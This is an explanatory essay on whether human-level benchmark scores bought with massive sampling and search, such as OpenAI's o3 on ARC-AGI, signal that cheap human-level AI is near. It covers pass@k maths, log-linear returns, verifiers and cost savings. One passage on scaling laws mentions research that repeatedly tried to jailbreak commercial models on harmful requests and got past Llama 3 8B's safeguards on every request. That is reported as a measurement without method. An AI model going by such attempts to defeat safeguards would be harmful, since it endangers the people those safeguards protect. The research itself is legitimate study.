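# Whether human-level scores reached by massive sampling and search mean that efficient human-level AI is near

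## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Developers can raise an AI system's score on a test without training it further by using more computation on each question. They might let the system write out pages of working before it answers, or run it on the same question hundreds of times. Some systems have reached human-level scores this way, at a price far above what a person would charge for the same work. Since late 2024, researchers have disagreed on whether such a score means that cheap AI of the same ability will arrive soon.

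The case that made the question concrete dates from December 2024. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had built a new model called o3 and gave a preview of it to ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 87.5% on 100 unpublished puzzles. It made 1,024 attempts at each one, at an estimated cost of $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle for the same kind of work. (The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model with lower scores, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains.)

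That result raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a score reached with a thousand attempts per puzzle shows that the system ARC Prize tested can do the task, or only that somebody paid for a great many guesses. The second is whether this expensive score makes it likely that an efficient system will follow soon, meaning one that can do the task for no more than a person would be paid.

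Whether a system reasons well is a separate question from whether a cheap version will follow. A system might reason well but need so much computation that nobody finds a way to run it cheaply, or a crude search with no skill behind it might find answers that developers then use to train a cheap and skilful model. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, lists a later model that scored 84.7% at $0.17 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, the version of the test that o3 took. This is only one benchmark, so it doesn't settle whether cheap models generally follow expensive ones.

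### One puzzle, and several ways to spend computation on it

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle gives the solver typically two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* that the puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and no knowledge of the world.

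Here is a very easy invented example. In the first pair, the input has a blue square at the left edge of an otherwise empty grid, and in the output that whole row is blue. In the second pair, the input has a red square in the middle of a row, and in the output the row is red from that square to the right edge. The new input has a green square two cells in from the left. The rule is that each square extends right to the edge of the grid.

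A language model receives this as text, with digits standing for the colours, and produces its answer one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, partly at random. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each token takes roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text so far. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore performs at least 16 billion operations per token. The computation used to run a model, rather than to train it, is called inference compute or test-time compute.

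Because the picks are random, two runs on the same puzzle can end differently. One might give the right grid, while another might colour in the whole row, which fits the first pair but not the second.

The most direct way to use more computation is to let a single run go on for longer. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On this puzzle, it might propose "fill the row", find that this doesn't match the second pair, and propose something else. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, the predecessor of o3, as a model of this type. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the better ones more likely. The developers found that o1's accuracy kept improving as they let it think for longer.

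Repeated sampling means running the model many times on the same puzzle, with each run independent of the others. The total cost is roughly proportional to the number of runs multiplied by their average length. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calculated in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) that the o3 preview generated about 55,000 tokens in each of its 1,024 attempts at a puzzle. ARC Prize estimated that one such attempt cost about $4.45. A single attempt therefore cost about as much as a person, and repetition accounts for nearly all of the difference in cost between o3 and a person.

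A system that generates a thousand candidate answers may be allowed to submit only one or two. Selection means choosing among the candidates without knowing the correct answer. The simplest method is a vote, in which the most common answer wins. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that, as she understands it, o3 arrived at its answers this way. Voting takes almost no compute. Having a second model grade every candidate takes more, which also counts as inference compute.

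Search also uses feedback along the way to decide what to try next. Mitchell gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined enormous numbers of possible continuations and rated the resulting positions with a formula that people had written. AlphaGo, which plays Go, used trained neural networks to judge which continuations were worth examining.

Ryan Greenblatt applied a related idea to ARC in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024). According to *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 pieces of code, including corrections to its own earlier code, and a vote decided which outputs to submit. On the invented puzzle, a program that fills the whole row would fail on the second pair, which is a reason to revise or drop it.

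It is not clear that o3 did anything of this sort. François Chollet, who created ARC, guessed that it searched through chains of thought, while Lambert thought plain sampling from one model was enough to explain the numbers. The phrase "brute force" is unclear for the same reason. Mitchell first applied it to the o3 result but then took it back, because a trained model guides each attempt instead of blindly trying every possibility.

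The harness is the software that supplies the prompts, keeps the notes and launches the attempts. Changing it can change a model's score a great deal, so a higher score from the same model does not always mean a bigger budget. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's results on a newer set of puzzles in the form of small games. At the same reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 98.6% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. The first run cost about $26,000 and the second about $17,000. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI had already tripled an earlier model's score on these games by changing two harness settings.

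### A right answer somewhere, and a right answer submitted

The usual measure for repeated sampling is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it for programming problems, where an attempt counts as correct if the program passes a set of tests. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So, for each problem, the chance of at least one success is

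1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. With k = 1 it is simply the single-attempt success rate, pass@1.

Chen and colleagues show three problems on which their model's single-attempt success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 84% on the second problem but only 5% on the third. With a hundred attempts, the chance on the third rises to 39%.

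Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate pass@k from a larger batch of attempts. They generate n attempts, count the correct ones, and calculate what fraction of all possible groups of k contain at least one correct attempt. If one of 200 attempts is correct, half of all possible groups of 100 include it, so the estimate of pass@100 for that problem is 0.5.

A model can score higher than another on pass@1 and lower on pass@k. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The first scores 50% however many attempts it gets. The second scores 10% with one attempt and nearly 100% with 256. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole pass@k curve for this reason.

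Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is right, which doesn't help a user who can't tell which one that is. OpenAI's o1 results on AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, are scores for submitted answers. OpenAI reports 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000. The o3 figure of 87.5% is also a score for submitted answers, not a pass@1,024, though Lambert at first used the pass@ notation loosely for it before correcting himself.

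The same OpenAI publication gives an example of the difference, measured in contest points. A version of o1 with extra training in programming attempted the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. It scored 213 points when a selection procedure chose the 50 from a larger pool, compared with an average of 156 if they had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without a selection procedure, which was above the gold-medal threshold. In effect, the contest's grader did the selecting, from 200 times as many submissions as a human contestant is allowed.

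A verifier is anything that checks a candidate answer, such as a suite of tests for a program, a proof checker like Lean for a mathematical proof, the worked examples in an ARC puzzle, or another model. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) formally separates producing a good candidate from picking it out. More sampling makes a good candidate more likely to appear, but picking it out reliably requires further information. Voting is a poor substitute for a verifier when right answers are rare, because it favours common answers. Brown and colleagues found that on mathematics problems, voting stopped improving at around 100 attempts, while the share of problems with at least one right answer among the attempts kept rising.

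Checking also has to be cheap. Suppose an attempt costs one cent and succeeds one time in 200. If an automatic check costs a tenth of a cent, the first verified success costs $2.20 on average. If a person must instead spend a dollar's worth of time reading each attempt, the average rises to $202.

A verifier that takes little compute can still be wrong. If the invented puzzle had only its first pair, "fill the row" would pass the check and still give the wrong grid. Real tests can also reject correct answers. Of 122 competitive programming problems that Brown and colleagues examined, 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. A verifier for finished answers also may not help much when a search has to choose between half-finished ones.

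ARC shows how far a program with very little intelligence can get by testing many candidate solutions when checking them takes little compute. The best entry in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that all of that year's entries together solved 49%, counting every puzzle that at least one team got right. The successful entries relied mostly on brute-force program search, which generates large numbers of candidate programs and keeps those that reproduce the worked examples.

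### What "human-level" means, and why the yardstick is a wage

A human-level score is one that matches people's scores on a stated set of tasks, so it depends on which people are tested and how many attempts they get. LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 people recruited online on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On the harder half, the average success rate was 47.8% at the first attempt and 64.2% within three. About ten people tried each of those harder puzzles, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. This last measure resembles pass@k, with people in place of samples. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The o3 preview's score of 87.5% is well above the average online worker's and below those two testers', though the comparison is rough because the puzzle sets differ.

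None of this amounts to general human ability. ARC Prize wrote that o3 still failed some very easy tasks and was not artificial general intelligence. OpenAI gave a similar caution about o1, which had beaten people with doctorates on a set of science questions. How a solver gets its answers also matters. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares models with people on ARC-style puzzles, partly to see whether a correct grid comes from the rule the puzzle's designer intended.

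Anyone who needs a task done can pay a person or pay for computation, so a system starts to compete on cost when its price falls to what a person would be paid. Estimates of that pay vary. ARC Prize used $5 per puzzle, and the philosopher Toby Ord used $3 in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* uses $0.30 to $0.60, based on one or two minutes of work at median wages. The choice hardly matters for a system that costs $4,560 per puzzle, but it determines whether a system that costs a dollar counts as efficient. ARC Prize points out that such fees mostly pay for a person's time and willingness to take part; the energy that the brain uses on one of ARC Prize's newer games would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

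### Two readings of an expensive score

One view is that an expensive success suggests a cheap one will follow, because the price of doing a task tends to fall fast once a system can do it at all. In December 2024, ARC Prize told readers to plan for o3's abilities to compete with human work fairly soon. Lambert expected those abilities to be effectively free within a few years.

On the other reading, the score mostly reflects how much was spent. Scores usually rise with spending, so a record set at a thousand times the usual cost may come from an old system run on a larger budget, and only a comparison at equal cost can show progress. Ord therefore took the o3 result as a preview of what might be affordable around 2030.

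## Why scores rise with the logarithm of the number of attempts

Researchers often find that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points to a score. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds roughly as many points as going from 10 to 100. This pattern is called log-linear returns, because the curve looks straight when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the compute. For repeated sampling, it follows from elementary probability and the fact that some tasks are much harder than others. The same mathematics can be used to estimate how much compute a better model would save.

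### From one task to a whole benchmark

A model that solves a task with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts. If p is 0.1% and the model makes 1,000 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of success. If p is 1% and the model makes 100 attempts, the chance of success is also about 63%. In both cases the model succeeds once on average. When p is small, (1 − p)^k is very close to e^(−pk), so the chance of success depends almost entirely on the product of p and k. A model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt therefore needs about a tenth as many attempts to have the same chance of success.

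A benchmark's score is the average of these chances over all its tasks, so the shape of its curve depends on how p varies between tasks. The table compares two invented benchmarks. In the first, every task has a p of 1 in 1,000. In the second, p ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1, and the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a quarter of them have p between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, another quarter between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and so on.

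| Attempts per task | Score if every task has p = 0.1% | Score if p is spread evenly on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 10 | 1% | 32% |
| 100 | 10% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 80% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 98% |

With equal difficulty, the score stays near zero until k approaches 1,000, and then nearly every task is solved at about the same k. The curve is a steep S that climbs from 20% to 80% with only about seven times as many attempts. With the even spread of difficulty, the score rises by 21, 24, 24 and 17 points for successive tenfold increases in k.

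The line is nearly straight because k attempts solve most tasks whose p is well above 1/k and few whose p is well below it. Making ten times as many attempts lowers this threshold by a factor of ten, which brings the next quarter of the tasks within reach and adds roughly 25 points. The gains are smaller at the two ends of the range because no tasks lie beyond them.

More generally, the slope at any point is roughly the percentage of tasks whose p lies within a tenfold range around 1/k. *DecompRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write modular code, formalizes this by defining a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the average number of attempts it needs. The curve then approximates a running count of the tasks, from the easiest for that model to the hardest. If a curve rises by five points per tenfold increase in attempts, only about 5% of the tasks fall within each tenfold range.

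Real curves are usually much flatter than the curve for equally difficult problems. Ord reports in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that scores for many combinations of model and benchmark rise from about 20% to 80% when inference compute increases a hundredfold, or about 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. Many of his examples involve longer reasoning, so the sampling formula may not apply to them directly.

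### Which spreads of difficulty produce a power law

Brown and colleagues had found that their sampling curves often fit a particular formula:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark, and b is unrelated to the slope in points. This is a power law, so the left-hand side shrinks by the same factor each time k grows tenfold. When the score is close to 100%, the left-hand side is roughly the share of tasks still unsolved. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve that share.

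Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is odd, because if each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, far faster than a power law. They checked this with Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 mathematics problems, and with attempts to trick several commercial models into answering 159 harmful requests. Failure fell exponentially on each individual problem or request, but for most of the models the average across all the problems or requests still followed a power law.

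A small number of very hard tasks account for the difference. As k grows, the easier tasks get solved and those that remain have smaller values of p, so average progress slows. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b at large k exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). For instance, if p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1), so b is 1. If b is below 1, tasks are concentrated near p = 0 and progress is slower.

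Other spreads of difficulty don't give a power law. Equal difficulty gives an exponential fall. The even logarithmic spread in the table eventually does too, because no task there has a p below 1 in 10,000, so the last unsolved tasks are solved quickly once k is well past 10,000. One of the real models, Llama 3 8B, behaved similarly. Attackers got past its safeguards on every request within their budget, so it had no tail of very hard cases, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

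In the middle of the range, a power law and a straight line on a log axis can be hard to tell apart. The constants that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for the largest Pythia model imply scores of about 17%, 47%, 73% and 87% at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. The successive gains are about 30, 25 and 15 points, so the curve would look fairly straight on a chart with a few noisy points.

This makes it risky to extend a curve beyond the data. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that power laws typically hold only at large k, and that some datasets may not follow one. A curve fitted to a few dozen attempts can therefore reflect a trend that slows as attempts increase. Their mathematics also assumes that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next, so it doesn't apply to searches that use feedback, such as repairing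 a program after seeing it fail.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmarks contain this mixture of tasks because designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers are more likely to report striking patterns. If so, the slope of a curve partly depends on how the designers chose the questions.

### What a straight line cannot show

The average curve alone cannot establish why scores rise slowly. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted the curves from Brown and colleagues in two ways. One assumed that attempts were independent and tasks varied in difficulty. The other assumed that every task had the same p but attempts became increasingly redundant, so that a thousand of them were worth far fewer than a thousand independent ones. Both fitted well at large k. The task-by-task check by Schaeffer and colleagues favours varying difficulty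 for the models they studied.

A log-linear curve also doesn't show how a system finds its answers. ARC Prize made this point in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), three months before the o3 result. OpenAI had published a chart showing o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rising in a straight line with the logarithm of its thinking time, and Ryan Greenblatt had found the same relationship on ARC puzzles when GPT-4o wrote more and more candidate programs. ARC Prize noted that brute-force search with no AI produces similar curves.

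Suppose a blind search tries programs written as strings of instructions, with ten instructions to choose from. There are 10^n programs of length n, so ten times as much computing lets the search try programs that are one instruction longer. If about equal numbers of the benchmark's puzzles need six, seven and eight instructions, each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same number of points.

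The curve's position is much more informative here than its shape. ARC Prize estimated that blind search would need more than 100 million programs per puzzle to beat ARC-AGI-1. Greenblatt's method scored 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle. These figures are for different scores, so they don't give an exact ratio, but GPT-4o's guidance clearly greatly reduced the search needed.

### Ord's advice on reading the charts

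In his January 2025 article for Forethought, Ord warned that a logarithmic cost axis makes weak returns look strong. A straight line on such a chart means that costs grow exponentially for steady gains. He called this the signature of brute force, but acknowledged that refined methods can have exponential costs too. He guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force but thought OpenAI's data offered little evidence for this.

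Ord wanted developers to show a whole curve. He would count it as substantial progress if a new system's curve levelled off at a higher score or had a steeper slope. His example of a steeper slope comes from game-playing programs, where alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. This halves the exponent in the computation needed to look ahead, so the saving grows with the depth of the search. He was less impressed by a curve that merely shifts to the left, which means that every score costs less by the same factor. He also asked for curves that cover overlapping ranges of cost, along with curves for brute force and for people. On a chart of machine-learning research tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the human curve climbs more steeply than those of the models.

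The request for overlapping curves is sound. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord used such an overlap to split one improvement into two parts. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. On hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored about 6 points higher with the same number of tokens. Letting it write up to 30 times as much added another 28 points. Without the comparison at equal length, readers might have attributed the whole 34-point gain to better reasoning.

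Slope is a less useful guide. If training made a model ten times as likely to solve every hard task, its sampling curve would move to the left but keep its slope, because the mixture of tasks would be the same. Ord would not count that as great progress, yet the model would need only a tenth as many attempts to reach the same score. He later observed that on ARC-AGI the slope usually stays the same from one generation of models to the next. His preference for steeper curves makes sense for judging whether a method will cope with ever harder problems, but predicting when an existing score will become affordable depends on how far the curve moves to the left.

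Slopes are also hard to measure from outside a company. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord estimated slopes from a few points on OpenAI's o1 chart, which had no numbers on its compute axis.

A system may also cost more to run simply because it is doing a larger task. To account for this, Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, suggests dividing the AI's cost by what a person would charge for the same task. A person's cost is proportional to the length of the task. Greenblatt expects models to behave similarly up to a certain length, after which extra compute helps less and less. On this view, a rising AI cost is a warning sign only if it rises faster than the human cost.

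Greenblatt's post illustrated the idea with invented curves. In a reply, Ord said that measured curves for several OpenAI models cross, so a later model can be cheaper at some task lengths and more expensive at others. Greenblatt responded that those curves came from cutting the systems off early, and that a system set up for a small budget would probably do better with it, which Ord accepted. Comparing systems where their costs overlap is therefore fair only if each has been set up to make good use of that budget.

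### How much a better model saves

Suppose that, over some range, a model's score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in its cost per task, C:

score = s + b·log₁₀(C)

Now suppose a later model scores d points more at every cost in that range. It reaches the same score at a lower cost C′, where

s + b·log₁₀(C) = s + d + b·log₁₀(C′)

Rearranging gives log₁₀(C/C′) = d/b. The later model therefore reaches the old top score for 10^(d/b) times less.

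If b = 5, d = 10, and the old model needed $1,000 per task to score 80%, the later model scores 90% for the same amount. Its score falls five points with each tenfold cut in budget, to 85% at $100 and 80% at $10. The ten-point gain therefore reduces the cost of scoring 80% by a factor of 100.

| Slope (points per tenfold increase in cost) | Saving if the later model is 5 points better | 10 points better | 20 points better |
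|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 25 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |

On a flat curve, raising the score takes many more attempts. When b is 5, ten more points take 100 times as many. The two scores that OpenAI's o3 preview achieved on ARC-AGI-1 imply a slope of about this size. A flat curve also means that a modest improvement in the model removes most of the attempts needed to reach the old score. This saving is small on steeper curves. In Ord's comparison of the two Claude models, the slope is about 19 points, so the 6-point gain at equal length only halved the length needed for the same score.

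Ten points may not be a modest improvement, however. If training multiplies every task's p by the same number, then with b = 5 it has to make the model 100 times as likely to solve each hard task to gain ten points. The saving is then the same hundredfold improvement in different units, not an additional benefit. But training might work less evenly, for example by teaching the model one missing skill that makes a whole group of nearly hopeless tasks easy. The formula converts a forecast of points into a forecast of cost, but the forecast of points still has to be justified separately.

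The assumption that the two curves are parallel has some support, but it is only approximate. Brown and colleagues found that models from the same family, tested on the same task, had curves of similar slope that were shifted sideways. According to the constants that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for Pythia on mathematics, the 12-billion-parameter model needs about 11 times fewer attempts than the 160-million-parameter model to match the smaller model's score at 100 attempts, and about 34 times fewer to match its score at 10,000.

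These Pythia models also show why d has to be measured with equal amounts of computation. The larger one has 75 times as many parameters, so it needs roughly 75 times as much computation per token. If both models write answers of similar length, the small one reaches either score with less total computation, even though it needs many more attempts.

### Where the formula fails

Some tasks are out of reach for a model at any realistic number of attempts. Brown and colleagues ran the Pythia models 10,000 times on each problem in a set from programming contests, and the models solved none of them. In theory, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually succeed, but a one-in-a-trillion chance per attempt is effectively zero. Ten thousand failures in a row show only that the chance of success per attempt is probably below about 3 in 10,000. A straight line through the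 solved tasks therefore does not guarantee that the remaining ones will follow. Similarly, if a more efficient successor cannot solve some of the tasks that the original system solved occasionally, no number of attempts will bring it up to the old score.

The slope can change as well. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which more training data makes the unsolved share fall faster with each extra attempt, until the difficulty of the data itself sets a limit. Levi found similar behaviour in simulations and in two small tests on real data, but these results don't establish how the largest language models behave. When the slopes differ, the formula depends on the later model's slope, because that determines how fast its score drops as its budget shrinks. In the example above, a later model with a slope of 10 would still score 90% for $1,000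 but would fall to 80% at $100, so it would save a factor of 10 instead of 100. A given lead at the top therefore saves less money when the curve is steeper, even though Ord regards a steeper curve as the deeper kind of progress.

Finally, the later model's curve may level off below the old score if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that passes. If the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, it produces about ten accepted wrong answers for every correct one, so its submission is right only 9% of the time. Further sampling doesn't help, because the system has already found an answer that passes. If the model is right once in ten attempts, the same verifier yields a correct submission 92% of the time. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes evidence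 from programming tasks that weaker models' solutions more often pass the tests wrongly, and that this caps their accuracy even with unlimited compute. A small model may therefore never match the old score by sampling, even if its pass@k curve climbs to 100%.

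## Experiments that give a fixed model more attempts

A new system usually differs from the old one in both its training and how much compute it uses on each problem, so a higher score could come from either. Researchers can separate the two by taking one trained model and varying only how many attempts it makes or how it searches. These experiments show how far more compute alone can raise a score, and where it stops helping. They don't show how soon a better-trained model will reach the same score with less compute, although a few include relevant comparisons.

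### Up to a million programs per problem

DeepMind's AlphaCode sampled more heavily than almost any system since. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that it wrote up to a million programs for each programming-contest problem but could submit only ten. People in these contests have about three hours to solve five to ten problems.

Each problem came with a few example inputs and their correct outputs. AlphaCode ran every program on these and threw out the ones that failed, about 99% of the total. Thousands could still remain, many of them the same solution written differently. A second model therefore generated more inputs, and the system grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on them. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. This order worked best, perhaps because correct programs are more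 likely than wrong ones to give the same outputs as each other.

On one set of problems that were not in the model's training data, the system solved 21.0% with 1,000 programs per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. The first two tenfold increases each added more than five points, and the last added 2.4. Li and colleagues found that the gains slowed less when they counted every program as a submission, so part of the slowdown came from having to choose only ten programs to submit.

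In ten simulated contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants, a little below the middle. Without the limit of ten submissions, it reached the top 48.8%, but its average number of submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8.

Li and colleagues also measured how many samples better methods can replace. A version with about a billion parameters and none of the team's later improvements solved 19.6% of the problems with a million programs per problem. With better training, prompts and selection, a model of the same size solved 18.0% with 10,000 programs and 24.1% with 100,000. Interpolating between those two results on a log scale suggests it would reach 19.6% with about 18,000 programs, roughly a fiftieth as many. The model is not fixed in this comparison, but the result is an early measured case of better methods reaching the same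 score with far fewer samples.

Two years later, Brown and colleagues tried plain repeated sampling on general-purpose models. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems that users had reported in software projects, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts, it produced at least one working fix for 56%, while the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. Very weak models gained even more in proportion. A model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt at each and 57% with 10,000.

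These are pass@k scores, so they assume that something can pick out the right answer. On SWE-bench Lite, the same tests picked the fix and graded it. Those tests were also inconsistent for 11.3% of the issues when Brown and colleagues ran them repeatedly on the same code, which gives a system with 250 attempts many chances to pass by luck. But the results were similar without those issues.

Repeated sampling was sometimes the cheaper option. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the issues for a total of $10.80. A single attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. The advantage of repeated sampling also depended on the task. With equal computation, a small Llama model found more right answers than one about nine times its size on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model was almost always better on programming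 contests.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether the rare right answers were lucky guesses. They read 105 chains of thought that led to the expected answer on school-level word problems, and judged more than 90% sound. They read 15 chains for problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time. Eleven were sound, one was not, and the other three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong.

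### Eight thousand programs for each ARC puzzle

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt applied a method similar to AlphaCode's to ARC-AGI-1. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes how he gave GPT-4o each puzzle as images and as several kinds of text, such as lists of the cells each coloured shape covered. The prompt was about 30,000 tokens long and included worked examples of careful reasoning that he had written by hand. GPT-4o had to reason about the hidden rule and then write a Python program to apply it.

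GPT-4o first wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle, and the software ran each one on the example pairs. If few or none of them worked, the software took the 12 that came closest and showed GPT-4o what each had produced. GPT-4o then wrote about 3,000 corrected versions. Finally, the software chose the answer to the new grid by a vote among the programs that got every example right. Greenblatt allowed three submissions per puzzle, as the original ARC rules did. With two submissions, the score fell from 50% to 48%.

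The table gives the results on 100 puzzles from the public test set. Greenblatt had developed the method on other puzzles.

| Set-up | Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus revision | about 8,000 | 50% |

With the best prompt and no revision, each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points, so a tenfold increase added about 10. Revision helped much more, fixing about a fifth of the puzzles that were still unsolved and raising the score from 37% to 50%.

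Greenblatt used the trend to estimate how much sampling these improvements replaced. Without revision, reaching 50% would have taken about 100,000 programs per puzzle with the best prompt and about 1.5 million with the first one. The final method needed about 8,000. Six days of work on prompts and revision therefore reduced the number of programs needed by a factor of nearly 200, with no change to the model. The exact factor is uncertain because these estimates extend the trend well past the data and, with only 100 puzzles, each score has a standard error of about 5 points.

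Greenblatt guessed that a typical online worker would score 70%, close to the 64% that LeGris and colleagues later measured. He estimated that reaching 70% through more sampling would take about 2 million programs per puzzle, even with revision. This estimate depends on revision continuing to fix a fifth of the failures at any scale, an assumption he called dubious.

Some of the attempts made up for weaknesses that had little to do with working out the rule. GPT-4o often misread the grids, and it could not read cell colours from images of grids larger than 12 by 12. Its programs also contained many small errors, such as being off by one row or column. Generating a thousand more programs raises the chance that one avoids these mistakes, but using a model with better image recognition would also raise that chance.

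Greenblatt first presented 50% as a record, then qualified this when commenters pointed out that an earlier system had scored 52% on the same public set. He had also used over 1,000 times as much computation per puzzle as earlier work, which might have scored higher with more computation. OpenAI charged about $40,000 for the whole project, including the trial runs. The public puzzles were on the internet and may have been in GPT-4o's training data, though Greenblatt thought this was very unlikely to explain much of the score.

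### Recognising the right answer

AlphaCode and Greenblatt's system could discard most wrong programs by running them on examples, but there is usually no such check for a mathematics problem that asks for a number. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Llama 3 8B from 100 to 10,000 on one problem set, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. To choose which answer to submit, they tried voting, a separate model that scored each answer, and a combination of the two. The largest gain for any method from the extra attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

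Voting can lower a score. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote among thousands of attempts will almost certainly pick the common wrong answer, so voting reduces the chance of being right from 20% to nearly zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses this effect to derive a ceiling on what voting can achieve.

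Tests can also mislead because they accept some wrong programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on two collections of short programming tasks. Each task had a small original set of tests and a much larger extended set. Programs that passed the original tests were accepted, and the extended tests were used to check which of those were correct. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also turned every number into a whole number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

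Weaker models wrote more incorrect programs that still passed the original tests, which capped their accuracy no matter how many programs they generated. For many of these models, the cap was below GPT-4o's score with a single attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program can do harm, for example through a hidden bug. They assumed that computation was free and that a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good. For all four models in this test, the best number of attempts was five or fewer. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and the programs that passed later came mostly from harder tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

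These limits depend heavily on the tests. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and for some models the number of wrong answers that passed grew so slowly that many more attempts were still worthwhile. A proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem because it accepts only valid proofs. The experiment shows why a score can look better than it is when the same tests both choose the answer and grade it. Stroebl and colleagues found the wrong answers that passed only because they also ran the extended tests.

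### Current models gain less from repetition

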